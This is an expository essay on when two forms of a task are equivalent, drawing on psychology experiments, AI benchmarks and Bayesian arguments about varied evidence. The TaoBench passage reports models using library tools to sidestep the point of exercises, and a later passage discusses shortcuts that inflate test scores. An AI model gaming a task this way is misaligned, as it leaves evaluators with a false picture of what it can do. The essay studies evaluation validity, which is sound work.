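Two statements are *logically equivalent* when they are true in exactly the same circumstances, like "Everyone who passed was over 12" and "Nobody aged 12 or under passed". A true mathematical statement is true in all circumstances, so any two true mathematical statements are equivalent. This includes "7 is a prime number" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers", although a child who can prove the first may have no idea how to prove the second.

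*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) defines two other relations. One is *informational equivalence*, which holds when everything in each representation can be inferred from the other, so that someone who had only one could construct the other. The numerals 73 and LXXIII meet this condition. The two statements about primes don't, because someone who had read only the first wouldn't know what the second said.

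Two representations are *computationally equivalent* if they are informationally equivalent and any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, give the example of multiplying 73 by 27 and LXXIII by XXVII. The product is 1,971 either way, but most people would much prefer to work with the Arabic numerals.

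Larkin and Simon admit that "easily" and "quickly" are imprecise, and say ease depends on the operations available to the solver. Two forms can therefore be computationally equivalent for one solver and not for another. In their example, someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters has great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces the distinction to a 1970s dispute about whether the mind contains image-like representations. Simon compared the differences between forms to the way a computer can store the same data in several arrangements, each suited to different processing.

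Larkin and Simon used a physics problem to show how much a task's form can affect the work of solving it. The problem has three pulleys and two weights, and the solver has to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. Larkin and Simon wrote it once as a list of formal sentences and once as a diagram, then applied the same four rules of physics to each. Both solutions take seven steps, but a solver who searches the list line by line has to examine 138 items, partly to check that no other rope is holding up a weight. In the diagram, the information for the next step is nearly always next to the information just used, so there is very little to search. The figure of 138 is based on an assumed search method, not on observations of people, and a solver who indexed the list would need to examine fewer items.

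A reasonable requirement for two forms to pose the same task is that they are informationally equivalent and have the same question and the same right answer. One form can still be much harder than the other. Logical equivalence is too weak a requirement, and computational equivalence is too strong, because hardly any two forms would meet it for every solver.

### One puzzle in several disguises

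In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves three disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote it as stories about monsters holding globes. In the Move version the monsters pass globes to each other, and in the Change version they change the sizes of the globes they hold.

| Disks and pegs | Monster Move | Monster Change |
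|---|---|---|
| A disk | A globe | A monster |
| The peg a disk is on | The monster holding the globe | The size of the monster's globe |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster can change its globe |
| A disk can't go onto a peg with a smaller disk | A globe can't go to a monster holding a larger globe | A globe can't become the same size as a larger monster's globe |

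Every legal move in one version corresponds to one legal move in the others, so the shortest solution has the same length in each. Yet *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that people took about twice as long to solve Change as Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs. *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993) reports that people in the 1977 experiments averaged under two minutes with the disks and half an hour on Change.

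Kotovsky and his colleagues attribute the gap to memory. To check a move in the Change version, the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size and compare it with another monster's globe while remembering an awkward rule. With real disks, the solver can check a move by glancing at the pegs.

The timing of people's moves supports this explanation. In every version, they began with a long series of slow moves that left them no closer to the goal, and then solved the puzzle in about a minute. Only the slow phase took longer in the harder versions. Once people had practised the rules enough to apply them easily, they could plan equally well whichever story they had read. Someone who stopped the experiment after ten minutes would have wrongly concluded that people working on the Change version couldn't plan.

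Zhang and Norman tested the memory explanation more directly by building rules into the objects. Each of 18 students solved the puzzle in three forms. With oranges on plates, students had to remember all three rules. With rings on poles, they had to remember only two, because nobody can remove a ring from underneath another. With full cups of coffee, they had to remember only one, because placing a small cup on a larger one would also spill the coffee. Students finished faster when they had fewer rules to remember, although the difference between rings and cups was too small to be sure of. All their mistakes broke rules that they had to remember.

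The cups may also have helped students see the best strategy, which is to get the smallest object into its final place first. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with cups but only 11 with oranges and 10 with rings. The form of a puzzle can make it easier both by reducing the load on memory and by showing people what to do.

Lewis and Spoor found that people solved the Change version in about half the time when they clicked on monsters on a screen instead of using paper, though the program let them make illegal moves. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only six people used paper, and they averaged 42 minutes, while a comparison group in the 1985 experiments needed 14.

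### Wason's cards

Psychologists agree that the monster and disk problems share one structure, but they disagree about whether different versions of a card puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966 do. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

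The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4, and typically no more than about 10% get it right. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox used a rule about drinking instead: "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19." Each of the four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old they were. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved a version with letters and numbers.

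Zhang and Norman list Wason's puzzle among those whose form changes the difficulty but not the formal structure. In both versions, the rule is "if P, then Q", and the solver has to check the card that shows P and the card that shows Q is false.

Other researchers, including Ken Manktelow, David Over and Jerry Fodor, argue that the two versions are different tasks. In the letters and numbers version, the solver has to find out whether the rule is true. In the beer version, the rule stays in force even when people break it, and the solver has to find those people. A 16-year-old drinking beer breaks the drinking law but doesn't make it false. If they are right, the students' success with the beer version doesn't show that they can test whether a conditional statement is true, and their failure with the letters version doesn't show that they reason badly about laws.

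In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater went further and questioned how the answers were marked. If people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger pack and want evidence about a general pattern, turning over the 4 can be a sensible choice. On that reading, many of the answers marked wrong are reasonable answers to a different question.

In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tried to separate the kind of rule from its familiar content by giving people an abstract permission rule: "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P." About 61% solved it, compared with 19% for a version with letters and numbers, so experience of drinking laws can't be the whole explanation. But Sherri Jackson and Griggs later traced much of this advantage to details of presentation. For instance, the cards in the permission version stated outright that someone had *not* satisfied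 the precondition, whereas a solver looking at a 7 has to notice that it isn't even. A fair comparison would give both rules the same kind of cards and the same instruction to look for violations, so that any remaining gap would be due to the rules themselves.

### Percentages and counts

Disputes about whether two forms are equivalent also arise over purely numerical problems. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. What is the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer?

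P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The same facts are much easier to use when they are given as counts, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage call *natural frequencies*. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive.

8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078

In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with probabilities and 46% with counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower success rates, of about 4% and 24%, but a similar advantage for counts.

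The two forms are nearly informationally equivalent. Anyone can recover the percentages from the counts, apart from rounding, and can turn the percentages into counts by imagining 1,000 women. But the forms are far from computationally equivalent, because whoever wrote the counts has already multiplied 990 by 0.096. A solver given the counts only has to choose the right two numbers, add them and divide.

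As with the bar chart, whether this is a fair simplification depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out why a doctor fails with percentages, the tester could ask the doctor only to convert them, by filling in how many of 1,000 women would fall into each group. A doctor who does that correctly and then solves the problem had failed because they didn't think of converting the percentages.

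### Arithmetic at the market and at school

People may also have learned to handle the two forms in different places. In 1985, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods in the streets and markets of Recife, Brazil. Posing as customers, they asked 63 questions about prices and change, and the children got 98% right. Later they gave the children a written test based on those sums. The children got 74% of the word problems right but only 37% of the sums without a story.

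One 12-year-old correctly charged 140 for four coconuts at 35 each, working it out by repeated addition. On paper, the child used the school method to multiply 35 by 4, but added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying and got 200. The calculation was the same both times, and the error shows that the child used a different procedure for each. The study included only five children, too few to say how common this is.

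Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature* in 2025, with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. A researcher might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the total was 37 rupees and the change 163. Nearly all the children handled such sums well at work, but they couldn't solve equally hard or easier problems in the abstract form that schools use.

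The researchers checked whether memorised prices, help from other people, stress or the incentive to get a real sale right explained the gap, and none of them did. The children could also solve imaginary market problems and spoken problems about concrete things, so they didn't need to be at a stall.

The study also included 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling. They did better than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them solved a market problem that over a third of the working children solved. If both groups had the same skill and the school form only added a difficulty, the schoolchildren should have done at least as well on the market problem as on the abstract sums. The results fit more naturally with two sets of methods, each of which works in the setting where children learned it, although each form could instead have its own difficulty, such as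 written symbols in one and keeping several totals in mind in the other. Anyone using only one of the tests would have badly misjudged half of what "can do arithmetic" usually means.

### Text, pictures and notation

Many AI models now accept pictures as well as text, so evaluators can give them the same problem in both forms. The simplest way is to photograph a page of text, but this mostly tests whether the model can read the photograph. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses four subjects in which experts already have two notations. A chess position can be a picture of the board or a line of letters and digits. A molecule can be a structural diagram or a string of symbols, and a tune can be sheet music or a text notation. A graph (a set of points joined by lines) can be a drawing or a table of 0s and 1s showing which points are connected.

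Software converted each text into a picture, and 21 models answered 3,200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of two of the strongest models.

| Subject | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, picture | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71% | 75% | 81% | 72% |
| Chemistry | 91% | 76% | 95% | 85% |
| Music | 81% | 34% | 58% | 35% |
| Graphs | 79% | 68% | 97% | 39% |

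A tester who used only sheet music would think GPT-5 knew almost nothing about tunes, because its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. But on chess, GPT-5 did slightly better with the picture, so pictures aren't always the harder form.

Tang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer to both forms of a question. GPT-5 did so 63% of the time. Some agreement would occur even if its answers to the two forms were unrelated, because it is often right in both. Its overall accuracy was 80.4% with text and 63.2% with pictures. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, unrelated answers would agree at this rate:

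P(same answer) = 0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) / 3 ≈ 0.53

Tang and colleagues use a baseline that assumes a model is equally accurate in both forms. At GPT-5's average accuracy, this baseline is about 60%, and they conclude that models barely coordinate their answers across forms. Using GPT-5's actual accuracy in each form gives a lower baseline, so GPT-5 was somewhat more consistent than their comparison suggests, but still far less consistent than one would expect from a chemist who can read both notations.

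When GPT-5 received both the drawing and the table for a graph, its accuracy rose to 99.9%. It evidently could analyse these graphs, and most of its errors with a single form had another cause. The result suggests that the difficulty was often in reading the problem. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no such benefit, scoring 94% with both forms and 97% with the table alone.

The researchers looked for specific obstacles, including the way models split text into chunks called tokens. Two neighbouring pawns, written "PP", may become a single token, which could plausibly make a chess position hard to read. But when the researchers split the text sensibly for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its accuracy on chess went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest this is because the model had never trained on text split this way. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't support the original explanation.

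Reading errors only partly explain why a model's answers change with the form of a task. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same content as text, as an image or as a mixture, and none answered consistently even after allowing for misread words. Colour and resolution still affected accuracy when a model had read the text correctly. Similarly, Beger and colleagues found that models solved far fewer ConceptARC grid puzzles when the grids were shown as pictures. The models often still stated the intended rule but failed to apply it.

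The form of the answer matters as well. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that some models can draw something accurately from memory but can't describe it in words.

These are mostly models from 2025, and the gaps may be smaller now. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaces parts of a written question with pictures, tested 42 models and found that extra training could reduce the gap. But *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (November 2026) still treated such disagreements as an open problem.

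### One theorem, two sets of definitions

Mathematics may be the easiest place to guarantee that two forms of a task are equivalent. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 exercises written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The exercises come from the mathematician Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts from scratch. *TaoBench* restates each exercise using definitions from Mathlib, the standard library of definitions and thousands of proved results that most work in Lean relies on.

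They tested four models trained to write proofs, one of them in two settings, and counted an exercise as solved if any of 128 attempts worked. On average, the models solved 63% of the Mathlib versions and 38% of Tao's. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) cites this as a drop of about 26%, but the drop is 26 percentage points, so the models solved about two fifths fewer of Tao's versions. General-purpose models, with eight attempts each, had smaller drops. GPT-5.1, for example, fell from 65% to 52%.

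The gap depended on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise needed.

| Definitions supplied with Tao's version | Exercises | Solved, Mathlib version | Solved, Tao's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 68% | 67% |
| 10 or more | 34 | 53% | 6% |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly to unfamiliar definitions, and that the exercises themselves are no harder. The first row doesn't really establish this, because those exercises contain no new definitions and so leave nothing extra to prove. New definitions can add a lot of work. In one exercise, a property passes from each whole number down to the one before it, and the solver must show that if *n* has the property, so do all smaller numbers. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Tao defines whole numbers, addition and order afresh, so the model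 first had to prove basic facts that Mathlib already contains.

The two statements are logically equivalent, but one needs a longer proof than the other. To find out whether unfamiliarity is also a problem, a tester could supply the missing facts along with Tao's definitions. If the model then succeeds, the extra proving was the obstacle. If it still fails, it probably can't work with the new definitions.

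Equivalence was also hard to achieve. GPT-5.1 translated the exercises and checked its own translations, but human experts still found problems in 33 of them. Some of Tao's exercises have no exact counterpart in Mathlib, so the experts accepted small differences if the main idea and the method of proof stayed the same. When the researchers removed Tao's definitions from the prompt, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B still solved 46 exercises, compared with 74 before. The models often did this by using Mathlib's tools to avoid the point of the exercise, in which case they were no longer doing Tao's task.

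Formal definitions can also make a problem easier. *MathAdv* (2026), another test of models that write proofs, includes problems that look difficult in ordinary mathematical language but need only a suitable example and a few checks once the definitions are written out.

### Telling the explanations apart

A gap in scores between two forms may mean that they pose different tasks, that one of them makes an extra demand, or that the solver's capability covers the task in only one form. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

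It is best to settle whether the tasks differ before looking at the solver's scores. One check is to give someone only one form and ask them to reconstruct the other. This exposes a small flaw that Tang and colleagues acknowledge in the chess questions. The text notation records whether each player may still castle, but a picture of the board doesn't, so a question that depended on castling would have an answer only in the text form. Reconstruction wouldn't reveal the disagreement over Wason's cards, where the tester also has to ask what would count as a right answer in each version.

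For large sets of questions, models can help find the suspicious pairs. Thomas and Thomas flag a rewording when most of the models they test answer the original correctly but fail the new version. Using this method, they found that 7 of 15 rewordings in one category of their own benchmark had changed the meaning. They also found four faulty rewordings among 129 groups of questions in another benchmark, MathCheck, and removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A person still has to inspect the flagged rewordings, since a rewording can be equivalent to the original and still be hard for every model.

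If the tasks are the same, the tester can look for an extra demand in one form by testing that demand separately and then removing it. Suppose a model answers 90% of chess questions correctly when the position is given as text and 60% when it is given as a picture. The tester asks the model to write out the position in each picture, and it gets half of them right. If it answers 90% of the picture questions about the correctly read boards, misreading was the obstacle, but if it answers only 60% of them, something else is wrong. The tester should also check the model's accuracy with text on those same boards, because they may have fewer pieces and easier questions.

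| Further observation | Different tasks | Extra demand | Narrow capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with unlimited time answers both forms | The right answers differ, or one form can't be answered | The right answers match | The right answers match |
| The solver does only the suspected extra step | Doesn't settle the matter | The solver often fails or is very slow | The solver succeeds |
| The tester removes the extra step and keeps everything else | The gap remains | The gap closes | The gap remains |

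A gap that remains is evidence of a narrow capability only if the tester has checked whether the likely demands explain it. Van Sprang and colleagues found that a model can read a picture correctly and still do worse with it. The tester can also look for positive evidence by finding out which method the solver uses when it succeeds. The Recife child's repeated addition works well for four coconuts but would be impractical for 35 × 412, so a larger order would show how far that skill extends.

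Training a model is a weaker test of what it could already do than removing a demand from the task. When training narrows the gap between text and pictures, as in TokenSwap, the model may have learned to apply what it already knew to pictures, or it may have learned the task separately for pictures. If practice on pictures of graphs also improved its answers about pictures of molecules, which it hadn't practised, that would suggest it had learned to read pictures better and was using knowledge of chemistry it already had.

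## Why agreement across different forms counts as evidence

A pupil who can find 15% of 80 when the problem is given in symbols, as a shopping problem and as a bar chart seems to have shown more than a pupil who gets three sums in symbols right. Philosophers of science call the general idea the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier say roughly that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. "Other things being equal" includes each piece of evidence being equally convincing on its own.

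The usual argument for the thesis is that different methods are unlikely to make the same error. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* attributes a simple version to the philosopher William Wimsatt. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, and they mislead for unrelated reasons, the probability that they all mislead is *p* to the power *n*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the reasons are unrelated, and they are often related.

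### Five successes

The teacher started with a probability of 0.5 that the pupil could calculate percentages, and thought any given form had a 0.6 probability of containing a shortcut. One right answer raised the probability that the pupil had this capability to 0.625. Suppose the pupil gets five sums right, all in the same form.

P(five right | capability) = 0.95^5

P(five right | no capability) = 0.6 × 0.95^5

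Likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

The probability is still 0.625. If the form has a shortcut, it works on all five sums, so the last four successes add nothing.

If the pupil instead succeeds once in each of five forms, and whether one form has a shortcut doesn't depend on whether the others do, a pupil without the capability would need a shortcut in all five.

Likelihood ratio = (1 / 0.6)^5 ≈ 12.9

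The probability rises to 12.9 / 13.9, or about 0.93.

Most real sets of forms fall between these cases. We can represent this simply by supposing that, with probability *s*, either all five forms have a shortcut or none does, and that otherwise whether each form has a shortcut is independent of the others.

P(shortcut in all five) = 0.6s + (1 − s) × 0.6^5

| Probability *s* that the forms stand or fall together | Likelihood ratio after five successes | Probability of the capability | Limit with ever more forms |
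|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 2.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 12.9 | 0.93 | 1 |

Even a small chance of a common shortcut limits how confident the teacher can be. If *s* is 0.5, five forms already raise the teacher's confidence to 0.75, and a thousand more of the same kind would not raise it above 0.77.

### When repeating a form is better

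The thesis has exceptions. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compare two positive results from one scientific instrument with one positive result from each of two instruments. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the instructions on a multiple-choice form are clear. If they are clear, pupils get an item right if and only if they have the capability. Otherwise, everybody guesses among four options. A pupil with the capability then has a 40% chance of answering correctly, compared with 20% for a pupil without it, so a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the capability.

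One success: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25) = 2

Two successes in the same form: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25²) / (0.8 × 0.25²) = 5

One success in each of two such forms: 2 × 2 = 4

Repeating the same form is better here than using two different ones. People who guess rarely get two items right, so a second success on the same form is evidence that its instructions were clear, which makes both answers more convincing. With two forms, the tester has only one success from which to judge each form's instructions.

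Bovens and Hartmann show that two positive reports from different instruments are stronger evidence than two from the same instrument only if 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than 1, where *r* is the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. With four answer options, *a* is 0.25, so repeating one form gives stronger evidence than using two only when a form has less than a one in three chance of being clear. If that chance is 50%, the likelihood ratio is 17 for repeating one form and 25 for using two.

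Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objects to modelling unreliable sources as random and models them as systematically biased instead. A biased form gives everybody the same result every time, for example because the list of options gives the answer away or the scoring program rejects every reply. To compare the two models, we can keep the 20% chance that a form is sound and suppose that an unsound form has a 25% chance of passing everybody and a 75% chance of failing everybody.

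| What an unsound form does | Likelihood ratio, same form twice | Likelihood ratio, two forms |
|---|---|---|
| Makes everybody guess afresh on each item | 5 | 4 |
| Passes everybody or fails everybody | 2 | 4 |

The only change is whether a form's errors repeat from one item to the next. When they do, a second success in the same form adds no evidence, and success in two independent forms is always stronger evidence than repeated success in one. The shortcut calculation is an example, since everyone in it passes every unsound form, with or without the capability.

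Guessing or shortcuts can produce correct answers on multiple-choice tests. A sensible tester would therefore ask several questions in one form, so that guessing is unlikely to produce a high score, and then change the form to look for shortcuts.

Both models assume that a sound form never makes mistakes and that an unsound one carries no information. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) drops both assumptions, and the thesis still sometimes fails. In this model the biased source gives positive reports more often than the reliable one, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The thesis fails when the biased source still has the higher ratio of true to false positives. Repeated success then makes it more likely that the source is biased, and positive reports from a biased source are in this case stronger evidence for the hypothesis. It seems odd to call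 such a source unreliable, so this exception is less worrying than the one about guessing.

### Two hard problems and one marker

Claveau and Grenier distinguish two ways evidence can vary. The sources can be unreliable for different reasons, or they can report on different consequences of the hypothesis. They find that the second kind can weaken support for the hypothesis even when the source is probably reliable.

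Their numbers fit a test with very hard problems. Suppose a model with the capability solves each problem 33% of the time, and a model without it 1% of the time. A program marks the answers and has a 75% chance of working. If it is broken, it has a 33% chance of accepting every answer, and otherwise it rejects every answer. Before seeing any results, the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability.

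When the program accepts the model's first answer, the probability that the model has the capability rises to 79%. Running the program again on the same answer doesn't change that probability. But if the program also accepts the model's answer to a different problem, the probability falls to 67%. This is because a capable model would solve both problems only about 11% of the time, while a program that accepts everything is certain to pass both answers. The probability that the program accepts everything rises from 8% to 39% after the first answer and to 67% after the second.

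Most examiners would check the marking if a candidate got full marks on a paper that good candidates usually fail. Here, the probability is reduced mainly because the same program marks both answers. Under the same assumptions, marking the second problem with a separate, equally trustworthy program would raise the probability to 0.93. Using that separate program to check the first answer again would be slightly better, at 0.94.

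This exception arises only when capable test takers are less likely to solve an item than the others are to fail it, which is normal for hard items. Claveau and Grenier also look at intermediate degrees of independence and find many more cases where the thesis fails. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb, though it holds in most of the cases they modelled.

*The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) disputes the failures that depend on intermediate degrees of independence between sources. Claveau's formula for these degrees gives some events a negative probability, such as −0.3%. Landes replaces it with a straight line between fully shared and fully independent sources, which for two forms matches the calculation with *s* above. With this measure, no new failures appear in any of the three models of unreliability.

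This defence is good but limited. It doesn't remove the original exception about guessing or affect the case of the two hard problems, which involves no intermediate degrees. Landes also proves the result only for two pieces of evidence, but in the shortcut example it holds for any number of forms, because lowering *s* always makes it less likely that all of them have a shortcut.

### How forms come to share errors

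The value of *s* depends on where the forms came from. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes three reasons why witnesses or instruments might agree without being independent: they rely on the same evidence, communicate, or have a common background. All three can produce the same correlations, so a tester can't identify the cause just by measuring how often the results agree.

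Answers can agree across different forms of a task for reasons other than the capability being tested. A language model may have seen a problem and its answer during training, and may recognise it in symbols, in words and in French. If the tester puts every form into one conversation, the model can copy its first answer into the others, just as a pupil can look back a page. One author may also write all the forms with the same habits. If every item asks for 10%, 15% or 20%, a pupil who can only work from a tenth of the amount can answer them all, whether they appear in sentences or on charts.

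Separate conversations prevent copying. Counting origins as well as forms helps with the other problems. Suppose one author wrote three of the five forms and a second author wrote the other two, and any shortcut that works on one of an author's forms works on all of that author's forms. Five successes then count as only two independent ones, so the ratio is (1 / 0.6)², or 2.8, and the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.74.

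Paraphrases written by a language model have the same weakness, since they may all keep whatever gave the answer away. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open-ended. For each rewrite, they picked one of four language models at random to write it and two others to review it, and the fourth settled disagreements. People who checked a sample of the rewrites judged that about 92% kept the right answer.

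Using four models for the rewriting makes the habits of any one model less important, but all four versions still come from one published question. A mistake in the original answer key would carry over to every version, and a tested model that had memorised the original could have an advantage on all of them. The four rewriting models may also share habits, because developers train most language models on similar text.

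### Choosing a form to rule something out

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown noticed pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown saw the same movement with other kinds of pollen and then with powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx. The physicist Jean Perrin later used a long series of such experiments to argue that the movement came from invisible motions within the fluid.

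These experiments had nearly everything in common, so they were not independent, and learning that one was misleading would be good reason to doubt the rest. They were useful because each ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had left open. Tests on other pollens showed that the shape of the first grains wasn't responsible for the movement, and tests on minerals showed that it didn't come from a vital force in living things. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when the favoured hypothesis leads us to expect the same result again and a surviving rival leads us to expect a different one.

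Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account of Brown's and Perrin's case but doubts that it covers agreement between simulations. If several simplified models of an epidemic all predict that a vaccine will end it, the real vaccine's success can't by itself explain why the simulations agree. Different forms of a test are more like Brown's experiments, since each one tests the actual pupil or AI system.

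Harris also notes that Schupbach's conditions guarantee only that confidence should rise, perhaps by very little. The size of the increase depends on how strongly the new form rules out the rival explanation. Suppose a pupil chooses 12 from a list of options, and the teacher worries that the pupil picked it because it was the only small number. The teacher then asks for a written answer to a similar sum, after checking it carefully and estimating only a 0.1 chance that it contains a shortcut. A right answer makes the odds that the pupil can do such sums 10 times higher.

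Combined ratio = 1.67 × 10 ≈ 16.7

The probability is now 0.94, slightly higher than after successes in five independent forms that the teacher hadn't checked.

### Training on many forms

Developers can also train a model on the different forms. Liu and colleagues trained models on their four formats and then tested them on new questions. The share of questions that GLM4-9B answered correctly in all four formats rose from 12.1% before training to 19.6% after. Extra training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice scores and left consistency across formats largely unchanged. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions was often enough to get most of the benefit.

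As with training on pictures, the model may have become better at using what it already knew, or it may have learned a separate trick for each format. It may also have learned something ordinary about the formats, such as how to complete a blank, which would remove an auxiliary demand. The test questions were new, so the model can't have memorised their answers in training. But the test used the same four formats as the training, so the results don't show which of these explanations is right.

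Agreement across forms loses value as evidence if a model has been trained on those forms in a way that makes shortcuts more likely. Suppose training on five forms raises the chance of a shortcut in each from 0.6 to 0.9, and the chances remain independent. The chance that all five forms have shortcuts then rises from about 0.08 to 0.59.

Likelihood ratio after five successes = (1 / 0.9)^5 ≈ 1.69

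Success in five trained forms is then worth about as much as a single success in one form was before.

That doesn't mean the model lacks the capability. Practising with symbols, prices and charts is a reasonable way to teach a pupil percentages, and it may work for a model too. If the developer knows from other research that this kind of training produces the capability 80% of the time, the starting odds are 4 to 1, and five successes raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.87. The developer can be fairly confident, but mostly because of the research on the training, not because the forms agree.

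A better test is to leave one form out of the training. If training on symbols and shopping problems also improves the model's answers about bar charts, separate tricks for those two forms are a poor explanation of the improvement. This test requires knowing what was in the training data, which is difficult when the data include much of the internet.

### Evidence of another kind

Another wording often has the same weakness as the earlier ones. In the table of five successes, a tester with *s* at 0.5 reached a probability of 0.75, and a sixth form of the same kind would raise it only to 0.76.

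The tester could learn more from how long the answers take. Someone who calculates should usually need longer for 17% of 83 than for 10% of 80, while someone who remembers the answers may need about the same time for both. Suppose 80% of people who calculate show this difference, and only 20% of those who use a shortcut do. Observing it multiplies the odds that the person is calculating by 4, which raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.92. Response time would be a poor measure for a language model because it depends on the hardware, but a tester could look at how much working the model writes before answering.

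Mistakes are useful for the same reason. A pupil who says that 17% of 83 is 14.01 has probably done the calculation and made a small slip, since the answer is 14.11. One who says 12 may be repeating the answer to a familiar question. Timing and errors can both mislead the tester. For example, a pupil might be slow with 17% of 83 just because the numbers are unfamiliar. But they would mislead for different reasons than a badly written item would.

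Researchers can also look at the mechanism inside an AI system. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with features specific to each language.

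When the researchers then replaced the model's internal features for "small" with ones for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a separate phrase in each of the three languages.

A common mechanism isn't enough by itself, because a shortcut that works in every form would also be one. The replacement experiment is more informative because it shows what the mechanism does when one of its inputs changes. But it tested only a simple task in a model from 2024, and the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

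A similar experiment on percentages would first find the activity that represents 80 when the question is written in symbols. The researcher would then give the model the bar chart and replace that activity with the activity that represents 60. If the answer changed from 12 to 9, the model would be using the same representation of 80 in the same calculation for both forms. If it stayed at 12, the model might have reached the two right answers in different ways.

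## Separating the capability from the method of testing

Pupils who do well on one multiple-choice test tend to do well on others. They may know the subjects, but they may also be good at eliminating wrong options, which helps in both history and arithmetic. Psychologists call variation in scores that comes from the form of a test a *method effect*. Correlating two multiple-choice tests can't show whether there is a method effect, because either skill with the format or related knowledge could make the scores agree. The usual solution is to test several constructs, each by several methods, and compare the correlations.

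### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out these correlations in a single table with four kinds of entry. They called a construct a "trait".

| Construct | Method | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability | Multiple-choice arithmetic and a repeat of the same test |
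| Same | Different | Validity value | Multiple-choice arithmetic and free-response arithmetic |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | Multiple-choice arithmetic and multiple-choice vocabulary |
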